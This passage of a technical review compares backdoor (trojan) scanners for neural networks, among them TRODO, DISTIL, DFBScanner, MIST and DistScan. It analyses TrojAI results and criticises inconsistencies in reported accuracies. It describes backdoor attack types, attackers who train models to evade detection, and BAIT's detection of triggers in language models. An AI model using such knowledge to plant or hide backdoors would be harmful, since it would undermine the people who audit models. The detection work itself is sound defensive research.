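Mirzaei and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, traffic signs (GTSRB) and photographs of public figures' faces (PubFig). For each dataset, they built separate test sets for all-to-one and all-to-all backdoors, each with 160 clean models and 160 trojaned ones (20 for each of eight attacks). They repeated this with adversarial training, which allowed changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value. That is a quarter of the 8/255 limit in the attacks by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, so the benchmark doesn't show how TRODO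 would handle more robust classifiers.

The rivals included Neural Cleanse and MM-BD, along with four others that had not been designed around unfamiliar images. ABS stimulates individual neurons and looks for one that strongly favours a class, K-Arm searches for triggers but concentrates on the most promising classes, FreeEagle optimises the network's internal activations to find a class with unusually high probabilities, and UMD looks for pairs of classes that share a trigger. The table gives average accuracy over the five datasets for ResNet-18 classifiers:

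| Scanner | All-to-one | All-to-one, adversarially trained | All-to-all | All-to-all, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 63.1% | 62.5% | 30.4% | 29.3% |
| K-Arm | 65.0% | 54.2% | 54.2% | 47.7% |
| FreeEagle | 76.3% | 72.3% | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| MM-BD | 79.3% | 62.1% | 48.7% | 37.2% |
| UMD | 75.4% | 58.0% | 76.1% | 57.7% |
| TRODO-Zero | 79.4% | 77.0% | 79.2% | 78.8% |
| TRODO | 90.7% | 87.3% | 87.5% | 86.1% |

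TRODO has the highest average in every column, and it loses only a few points when the attacker uses many target classes or adversarial training. This fits its design, which adds up rises in confidence regardless of the class predicted. But MM-BD did better on the all-to-one CIFAR-100 models, classifying 88.5% of them correctly compared with 86.7% for TRODO.

The fairest comparison for MM-BD is TRODO-Zero, because neither scanner needs images from the training distribution. The two scanners have almost identical averages on normally trained all-to-one models. TRODO-Zero does better in the other three columns, where MM-BD's accuracy falls sharply.

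Mirzaei and colleagues report that TRODO beat earlier scanners by 11.4 percentage points on normally trained classifiers and 24.8 points on adversarially trained ones. The first figure is its lead over MM-BD in the all-to-one results. The second matches its lead over ABS, which scored 62.5%. But FreeEagle scored 72.3% on the same models, so TRODO's lead over the best earlier scanner was 15.0 points.

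Some of the competing scanners' all-to-all results are also inconsistent with the test as described. Mirzaei and colleagues write that they held ABS and Neural Cleanse to a false-positive rate of 5%. Because half the models are clean, a scanner with that rate would score at least 47.5% even if it missed every trojan. ABS scored 30.4%, which would mean it flagged at least 39% of the clean models. Neural Cleanse scored 23.1%, which would mean false alarms on more than half of them. Calling every model clean would have scored 50%. Either the thresholds did not work as intended or "accuracy" meant something else for these scanners, so TRODO's large leads over them in the all-to-all tests are hard to interpret.

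### Results for each attack and network design

The averages hide large differences between attacks. These are TRODO's lowest and highest accuracies on each dataset, using equal numbers of clean and trojaned models:

| Dataset | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 68.1% (SSBA) | 100% (Blended) |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.8% (SIG) | 100% (WaNet) |
| Traffic signs | 75.8% (Blended) | 99.8% (WaNet) |
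| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% (SIG) | 99.5% (BPP) |
| Faces | 80.4% (Color) | 100% (BPP) |

SSBA creates a different, nearly invisible trigger for each image. Blended mixes in a faint picture, SIG adds a wave pattern, WaNet warps the image, BPP reduces the number of colour levels, and Color shifts the colours. No single attack was hard to detect on every dataset. TRODO detected Blended perfectly on MNIST but did worst on it for traffic signs, and its accuracy on SSBA ranged from 68.1% for MNIST to 90.4% for faces. A good average over all eight attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well the scanner will detect a particular attack on a new dataset.

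TRODO's eight results for traffic signs average 90.8%, but the main table gives 96.6% for all-to-one backdoors and 92.6% for all-to-all ones. For CIFAR-10 and faces, averaging the individual results gives the same all-to-one figures as the table. If 90.8% were correct for traffic signs, TRODO's overall all-to-one average would fall from 90.7% to 89.6%.

TRODO also did worse on vision transformers than on ResNets. It averaged 82.8% for all-to-one backdoors and 81.9% for all-to-all ones, compared with 88.5% and 86.9% for PreAct ResNet-18. TRODO-Zero averaged 73.7% and 75.6% on the transformers. The transformer tests used only five trojaned models per attack, so they are less precise than the ResNet tests. TRODO's lowest result for a whole dataset was 73.1%, on adversarially trained face recognisers with all-to-all backdoors.

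TRODO still had the highest average of the scanners tested on transformers. The comparison with K-Arm is doubtful, though, because K-Arm's ten all-to-one accuracies for transformers match its accuracies for PreAct ResNet-18 to within 0.1 points. Separate tests on such different networks would be very unlikely to agree so closely.

Mirzaei and colleagues also tested TRODO against attackers who know how it works and train the classifier to evade it. TRODO's lowest average accuracy in these tests was 74.1%, on adversarially trained classifiers with all-to-all backdoors, compared with about 86% on the corresponding classifiers without the evasive training.

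### The TrojAI rounds

Models from the TrojAI programme are a more independent test because a separate team built them. Nearly half of the models in each round contain trojans, and the triggers include patches and photo filters, some of which work only under certain conditions. The table compares TRODO with K-Arm, its closest rival here, and with MM-BD:

| Round | TRODO | K-Arm | MM-BD | TRODO's time | K-Arm's time |
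|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.2% | 91.3% | 68.8% | 152 s | 262 s |
| 1 | 85.7% | 90.0% | 73.2% | 194 s | 284 s |
| 2 | 78.1% | 76.0% | 55.8% | 107 s | 1,743 s |
| 3 | 77.2% | 79.0% | 52.6% | 122 s | 1,634 s |
| 4 | 82.8% | 82.0% | 54.1% | 118 s | 1,581 s |
| 11 | 61.3% | no result | 51.3% | 984 s | no result |

K-Arm was 1.8 to 5.1 points more accurate than TRODO in rounds 0, 1 and 3, and TRODO was slightly more accurate in rounds 2 and 4. In round 11, where only TRODO and MM-BD have results, TRODO's accuracy was 61.3%, not far above the roughly 50% expected from guessing. So the evidence for TRODO is considerably weaker on models built by others than on the main benchmark.

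TRODO has a clearer advantage in speed. In rounds 2 to 4, it took about two minutes per model on a single graphics card, while K-Arm took 26 to 29 minutes. UMD took more than 25 hours per model in round 4. MM-BD was also fast, at about three minutes, but much less accurate. TRODO also requires the defender to train a surrogate for each new network design, but the defender can reuse it for many scans.

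These accuracies are not comparable with scores on the programme's public leaderboard. According to Reese and colleagues, the leaderboard first ranked detectors by the cross-entropy between their predicted probability of a trojan and the true answer, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. For a clean model, a predicted probability of 0.9 gives a cross-entropy of 2.3 and one of 0.999 gives 6.9, even though both lead to the same wrong decision. Teams responded by capping their probabilities.

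The programme later switched to AUROC, which needs no threshold. TRODO's accuracy depends on its threshold as well as on how well its signature ranks the models. Low accuracy in round 11 could have occurred because the signature failed to separate the models, or because the surrogate gave a poor threshold even though the signature separated them fairly well. An AUROC for TRODO's signature would help distinguish these explanations.

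### The choice of images and the confidence setting

TRODO uses a validation dataset to set its limits, and Mirzaei and colleagues tested four choices. They state that each dataset also supplied the OOD images for the scan. The columns show the data on which the suspect classifiers had trained:

| Validation and OOD images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | CIFAR-100 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
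| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 94.6% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 69.5% | 72.1% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 92.3% | 82.6% | 84.3% | 74.3% | 73.2% |
| STL-10 photographs | 70.9% | 96.8% | 95.2% | 82.0% | 85.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 91.2% | 91.0% | 96.6% | 86.7% | 88.1% |

The size limit ε and the threshold τ were almost the same for all four datasets, so the OOD images probably caused most of the differences. Replacing clothing images with STL-10 photographs reduced accuracy from 94.6% to 70.9% for MNIST classifiers but raised it from 78.7% to 96.8% for CIFAR-10 classifiers. A defender who chose unsuitable OOD images could therefore lose about as much accuracy as TRODO gains over many competing methods.

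Mirzaei and colleagues interpret this as support for near-OOD images. They measured the distance between datasets with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the average and spread of image features from a pre-trained network. Of the four datasets, clothing was closest to MNIST and gave the best result, while STL-10 was furthest and gave the worst. The pattern didn't hold exactly for CIFAR-10, where Tiny ImageNet was slightly closer than STL-10 but gave a result 5.8 points lower.

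STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, so most of its images would count as ID for a CIFAR-10 classifier before TRODO distorts them. The best result in that column therefore came from images that are OOD only if the distortions make the objects unrecognisable.

The last row, for Tiny ImageNet, is identical to the results for standard TRODO, which is supposed to scan with distorted images from the classifier's own training distribution. But TRODO-Zero, the version that scans with Tiny ImageNet, had an accuracy of 82.7% on CIFAR-10, so it is unclear which images produced the 90.7% average.

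The number of images mattered much less. TRODO-Zero averaged about 79.4% with 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images and 77.3% with 100.

The boundary confidence level γ, which determines ε, is normally 0.5. Average accuracy over the five datasets was 90.7% at that setting, 86.4% at 0.4 and 86.2% at 0.6. It fell to 83.8% at 0.2 and 81.6% at 0.8. The default was the best setting for every dataset except faces, where 0.6 did better.

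Results within single datasets were erratic. CIFAR-10 accuracy was 91.0% with a permitted change of 0.5, 81.0% at 0.6 and 87.5% at 0.7. These swings are far larger than the ±1.5 spread that Mirzaei and colleagues report over repeated CIFAR-10 runs, and there is no obvious reason why gradually increasing the permitted change would cause them. A defender would also need known trojaned models to check whether 0.5 works well for a new dataset.

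### How often an alarm would be right

Half of the models in the benchmark contain trojans, but the share in a public repository is probably far smaller. Mirzaei and colleagues do not give separate false-positive and detection rates for TRODO. If its false-positive rate were 5%, the rate they aimed for with several rival scanners, 95% of clean models would pass. Accuracy on a balanced test is the average of that share and the detection rate, so an accuracy of 90.7% would imply a detection rate of 2 × 90.7 − 95, or 86.4%.

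If one model in a hundred is trojaned and the defender scans 10,000 models, TRODO would flag about 86 of the 100 trojaned models. It would also flag 5% of the 9,900 clean models, which is 495. Only 86 of the 581 alarms, or about 15%, would be correct.

The answer depends strongly on the assumed false-positive rate, even though the balanced accuracy is the same in every row:

| Assumed false-positive rate | Implied detection rate | Share of alarms that are right |
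|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82.4% | 45% |
| 5% | 86.4% | 15% |
| 10% | 91.4% | 8% |

TRODO could still help a defender decide which models to examine more closely. In the 5% case, the defender would investigate 581 models instead of 10,000, and only about one in 700 of the models that passed would contain a trojan. But an alarm alone would be poor grounds for rejecting a model or accusing its supplier.

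### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

Mirzaei and colleagues acknowledge that preparing TRODO for a new network design takes time, and they tested only common designs.

Mirzaei and colleagues also note that TRODO scans classifiers and would need changes to work on other systems, such as object detectors, which find and label several objects in one picture. *DISTIL* (2025), a later trojan scanner, covers both. Mirzaei and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical results assume noiseless data and that their analysis of backdoors extends only to two-layer networks. The smallest network in their main tests has 18 layers.

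## 2025 and 2026: scanners that look beyond output confidence

Most of the trojan scanners that followed TRODO measure something other than the rise in MSP on unfamiliar images. DISTIL reconstructs possible triggers, DFBScanner inspects a classifier's weights, MIST compares successive versions of a network, and DistScan counts the classes that an object detector predicts. Only DISTIL includes a direct comparison with TRODO, in which it was about 10 percentage points more accurate on one benchmark and 3 points on another. No independent team appears to have published a replication of TRODO's results.

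### DISTIL: searching for triggers with an image generator

Hossein Mirzaei, who led the work on TRODO, also led *DISTIL*, which appeared at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025. *DISTIL* begins with the objection that scanners such as Neural Cleanse, which look for a trigger by adjusting pixels, may instead find an ordinary adversarial perturbation. Clean classifiers are vulnerable to these too, so a pattern that changes the predicted class is weak evidence of a backdoor.

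DISTIL restricts the search with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a realistic picture remains. To test whether a backdoor turns frogs into trucks, DISTIL does the following:

1. Start the generator from random noise and run it for 50 steps.
2. At each step, use the suspect classifier's gradients to steer the picture towards a higher probability of "truck" and a lower probability of "frog".
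3. Add fresh noise at each step, to discourage fragile perturbations.
4. Keep the final picture as a candidate trigger if the classifier gives it a high enough probability of being a truck, for example 0.95. Otherwise try again, up to five times.
5. Add the candidate to other photographs of frogs, and average the probability of "truck" minus the probability of "frog".

Suppose the candidate gives three frog photographs "truck" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, and "frog" probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.05. The score is the average difference, (0.93 + 0.85 + 0.80)/3, or 0.86. DISTIL repeats this for every pair of classes and uses the highest score.

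DISTIL therefore still relies on softmax probabilities, both to accept a candidate and to score it. The main difference from TRODO is that a candidate has to work on photographs that weren't used to create it, whereas TRODO never tests whether one change works on many images.

### How far the objection applies to TRODO

TRODO's changes are too small to reproduce a visible patch, so it probably finds ordinary adversarial perturbations as well. It can still work without recovering the trigger, as long as its changes raise the MSP more in trojaned classifiers than in clean ones. But clean classifiers differ in how easily they can be perturbed, so TRODO could misclassify an unusually sensitive one as trojaned.

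*DISTIL* adds that if the attacker used adversarial training, a pixel search may produce a pattern that fools a clean classifier more than the trojaned one. The TrojAI models allow a rough check, since round 3 had the same design as round 2 but added adversarial training. From round 2 to round 3, TRODO's accuracy fell by 0.9 points and DISTIL's by 1.1, so adversarial training seems to have made little difference to either.

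A test of DISTIL without its image generator gives the general objection more support. Searching the pixels directly instead lowered accuracy by 8.6 to 24.1 points across six TrojAI rounds, even though this version also had clean training images. Removing only the added noise lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 4.0 points. Restricting the search to realistic images therefore helped a lot in finding triggers, which is not quite what TRODO does.

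The supplement to *DISTIL* makes a different criticism, that TRODO may miss trojans if the OOD images are unrepresentative or the perturbation method is too weak. TRODO's own tests had already shown how much the choice of images matters.

### DISTIL and TRODO on the same models

The direct comparison used classifiers from BackdoorBench, with eleven attacks on each of three datasets, and six rounds of TrojAI models. These are the average accuracies:

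| Models | TRODO | DISTIL |
|---|---|---|
| BackdoorBench, CIFAR-10 | 81.0% | 90.4% |
| BackdoorBench, traffic signs | 78.6% | 88.7% |
| BackdoorBench, Tiny ImageNet | 76.1% | 86.2% |
| TrojAI, rounds 0 to 4 | 82.0% | 81.7% |
| TrojAI, round 11 | 61.3% | 80.4% |

TRODO came third of twelve scanners on BackdoorBench and beat DISTIL on only three of the 33 combinations of attack and dataset. The gap between them was largest for an attack on traffic-sign classifiers that creates a different trigger for each image. TRODO scored 64.5% on it, and DISTIL scored 91.3%.

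TRODO also did worse on the BackdoorBench models than in its original tests. Mirzaei and colleagues had reported 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10 classifiers with the WaNet attack, but its accuracy on BackdoorBench was 80.0%. The BackdoorBench models covered more network designs, which may explain part of the drop.

DISTIL's advantage on TrojAI comes entirely from round 11, whose models had up to 130 classes and up to four triggers. TRODO's six TrojAI scores are identical to those in its original paper, so they add no new evidence about TRODO.

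The TrojAI comparison also favours DISTIL because DISTIL's settings were chosen using the programme's training models, whereas TRODO's come from one clean surrogate. With fixed settings, DISTIL averaged 75.9% over the six rounds, below TRODO's 78.6%, although it was still ahead in round 11. The same DISTIL scores are labelled as accuracies in the main paper and as AUROCs in the supplement, so it is unclear which they are.

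Testing every pair of classes is slow. A classifier with 130 classes has 16,770 ordered pairs, and DISTIL took an average of 14.4 hours per model in round 11. A faster version tests each target class with only one source class, the one whose features are least similar. It took about 12 minutes per model, but accuracy in that round fell from 80.4% to 75.6%.

### DFBScanner: traces in the last layer

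DFBScanner, which Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, introduced, doesn't run the classifier at all. It reads only the weights and biases of the last layer, which turns an image's features into logits. If f is the list of features, the logit for class i is

zᵢ = wᵢ · f + bᵢ

where wᵢ is the list of weights for that class and bᵢ is its bias, a constant.

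A trigger changes the features from f to f + δ. For the target class t to beat another class j by a margin of Δ, the network needs

(w_t − w_j) · f + (w_t − w_j) · δ + (b_t − b_j) ≥ Δ

Suppose a classifier gives "frog" a logit 6 higher than "truck" on a clean photograph of a frog. For "truck" to win by 2, the trigger has to shift the difference by 8. This can happen if the earlier layers respond strongly to the trigger, or if the weights for "truck" align more closely with that response. A higher bias for "truck" also helps, because it reduces the gap the trigger must close.

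Training tends to produce such changes. Each time the network trains on a triggered frog labelled "truck", gradient descent adds a multiple of the image's features to the weights for "truck". The multiple is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of "truck", so the weights change most while the network still gives "truck" a low probability. Reese and colleagues describe a related effect. In many networks the features can't be negative, and triggered images with many different features must all be classified as the target class, so that class develops unusually large positive weights.

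Yu and colleagues found that this trace varies. Some trojaned networks had a high average weight for the target class, some had a high bias, and others differed only in how the weights were spread. An older scanner that checks only the average weight detected 64.1% of their trojaned classifiers and wrongly flagged 11.4% of the clean ones.

DFBScanner scores each class by averaging a selection from 62 measures of the class's weights and bias. It then compares the pattern of scores with the average pattern from clean classifiers. If they differ too much, it reports a trojan and names the highest-scoring class as the target. Because it compares whole patterns instead of looking for one outlier, it can also detect all-to-all backdoors, and it detected all 120 in the tests.

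### DFBScanner's results

Yu and colleagues trained 5,124 trojaned classifiers, but their headline result of 97.17% detection with 0.95% false positives comes from a smaller set:

| Test set | Trojaned | Clean | Detected | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller set | 1,200 | 210 | 97.17% | 0.95% |
| Full set | 4,320 | 382 | 97.22% | 4.19% |

There are 2 false positives among the clean classifiers in the smaller set and 16 in the full set. The difference in false-positive rate matters a lot when trojans are rare. If one model in a hundred is trojaned, about 51% of alarms would be correct at the lower rate, but only 19% at the higher one.

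The scan takes about 1 millisecond on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to load the model. Preparing the scanner takes far longer. Yu and colleagues trained another 160 clean and 864 trojaned classifiers to choose the measures and thresholds for each network design and dataset. When they left half of the attacks out of this preparation, DFBScanner still detected 88.2% of trojaned CIFAR-10 classifiers and at least 96% on the other datasets, so detection doesn't seem to require preparing for each attack.

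Network design mattered more. On CIFAR-10, DFBScanner detected every trojaned ResNet-18 but only 80% of trojaned VGG-16 networks and 66% of trojaned small convolutional networks. Yu and colleagues suggest that VGG-16 and the small convolutional networks spread the trace over several final layers.

TRODO was not among the seven scanners in the comparison. MM-BD, which also searches for unusually strong outputs, detected 38.7% of the trojaned classifiers and wrongly flagged 21.4% of the clean ones. On an equal mix of clean and trojaned models, its accuracy would be 58.6%. *DISTIL* reports an average of 75.6% for MM-BD on BackdoorBench, so the choice of test models can change one scanner's result by 17 points. TRODO's published scores therefore can't show how it would compare with DFBScanner. Results on standard attacks may also be too optimistic, since attackers can design trojans to be harder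 to detect. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition motivated by this problem.

### MIST: comparing two versions of a network

*Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) covers the case where an organisation updates a trusted network with new data that may contain poisoned examples. Its scanner, MIST, checks whether the update changed the network's internal activity more than a clean update would.

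MIST runs the classifier from before and after an update on clean test images. For each predicted class, it makes a histogram of the values inside one late layer and measures the distance between the old and new histograms. To learn how much clean updates normally change these histograms, it first trains and updates 15 networks on trusted data. It then measures the Mahalanobis distance between the suspect update's results and those of the 15 clean updates. With ten classes, it reports a trojan if the squared Mahalanobis distance exceeds 29.6, a limit that only one clean update in a thousand should exceed if the histogram distances are normally distributed.

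MIST's average accuracy was 95% over eight attacks and four datasets, compared with 75% for the best of three older scanners, which did not include TRODO. Accuracy fell to 89% when Pasini and colleagues inserted another clean update before the suspect one, because legitimate changes had also accumulated. All the tests used ResNet-18. MIST needs the trusted earlier version and its training data, so it can't help a buyer who receives only a finished model, which is the case TRODO was meant for.

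### What the TrojAI programme's blind tests found

Teams in the TrojAI programme sent their scanners to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which ran them on models the teams could not see. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours, so they might gradually tune a scanner to the hidden models. The evaluators kept another set of models to check for this. In some later rounds, they released only one clean and one trojaned model as examples.

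Reese and colleagues identify two main kinds of scanner. Trigger inversion, which Neural Cleanse and DISTIL use, was "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as models grew larger. Weight analysis, which DFBScanner uses, was much faster and worked best on smaller models when the scanner had clean and trojaned examples to learn from. In large networks, the traces that trojans left in the weights became too faint to be statistically significant.

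One weight-based scanner's results varied widely between rounds. Its AUROC was 0.99 on the image classifiers in round 11, TRODO's worst round. On object detectors, its AUROC was 0.96 in round 10 but 0.52 in round 13, where the best scanner reached 0.93.

The task is difficult partly because a network's hidden units have no natural order, so the same position in the weights can have different roles in two separately trained networks. Sorting the weights by value removes this problem, and raised the AUROC from 0.44 to 0.90 on a group of vision transformers trained from random starting weights. But sorting also discards information about position, and lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80 on the round 11 ResNets.

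Results from trigger inversion also varied. In rounds 2 to 4, one team's scanner had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.92 on image classifiers, while another's had 0.61 to 0.71. Scanners of both kinds needed substantial changes before they worked on a new type of AI system, such as a language model.

The final report suggests using weight analysis as a quick first check and trigger inversion to confirm its alarms, since the recovered trigger is evidence a person can examine. TRODO produces only a score, so it would fit better as a first check.

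BAIT, a very successful scanner for language models, uses output probabilities, although scanning for confidence on OOD images is not one of the report's main categories. Language models produce text in short pieces called tokens, and softmax gives each possible next token a probability. If a backdoor makes a model produce a fixed sentence, each token in that sentence strongly predicts the next. BAIT tries each token as a possible start of the sentence, adds it to ordinary prompts, and looks for a continuation that stays highly probable throughout.

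BAIT had an AUROC of 1.00 in round 19, and again on a revised version of the test without further tuning. This is good evidence that a trojan can detectably affect a model's confidence. However, BAIT can look for high probability over a whole sequence of tokens, while an image classifier gives only one set of probabilities per image.

### DistScan: the classes that an object detector predicts

An object detector first proposes many boxes, each with a class and a score, and then removes boxes that overlap too much. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, found that the mix of classes among the proposed boxes can help reveal a backdoor. In a clean detector, this mix is close to that of the training data, but poisoned training shifts it, even on images without a trigger.

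DistScan counts the proposed classes over a set of clean images and compares their shares with those in the training data. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which for two sets of shares p and q is

JS = ½ · Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ · Σ qᵢ · ln(qᵢ/mᵢ)

where mᵢ is the average of pᵢ and qᵢ. The result is zero if the shares are identical. In an invented example with three classes:

| | Car | Person | Dog | JS from training data |
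|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Clean detector | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.0003 |
| Trojaned detector | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.051 |

DistScan averaged 97.0% accuracy on 288 detectors built on two network designs. Wang and colleagues chose each threshold to give the best accuracy on those same detectors, so this figure is optimistic. The AUROCs, which need no threshold, ranged from 0.91 to 1.00. On another 360 detectors, with more attacks and network designs, the average AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.73 and 0.58 for two other scanners.

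Like TRODO, DistScan looks for a trojan in a model's outputs, but it needs neither the weights nor any perturbation. It does need the class frequencies of the training data, which a supplier may not disclose.

Much of the signal comes from predictions in which the detector has very little confidence. DistScan counts every box with a score of at least 0.0005. Raising that threshold to 0.05 reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 71.3% for one network design on PASCAL VOC. The MSP would exclude such weak predictions, and TRODO would miss a shift towards one class unless the average MSP also rose.
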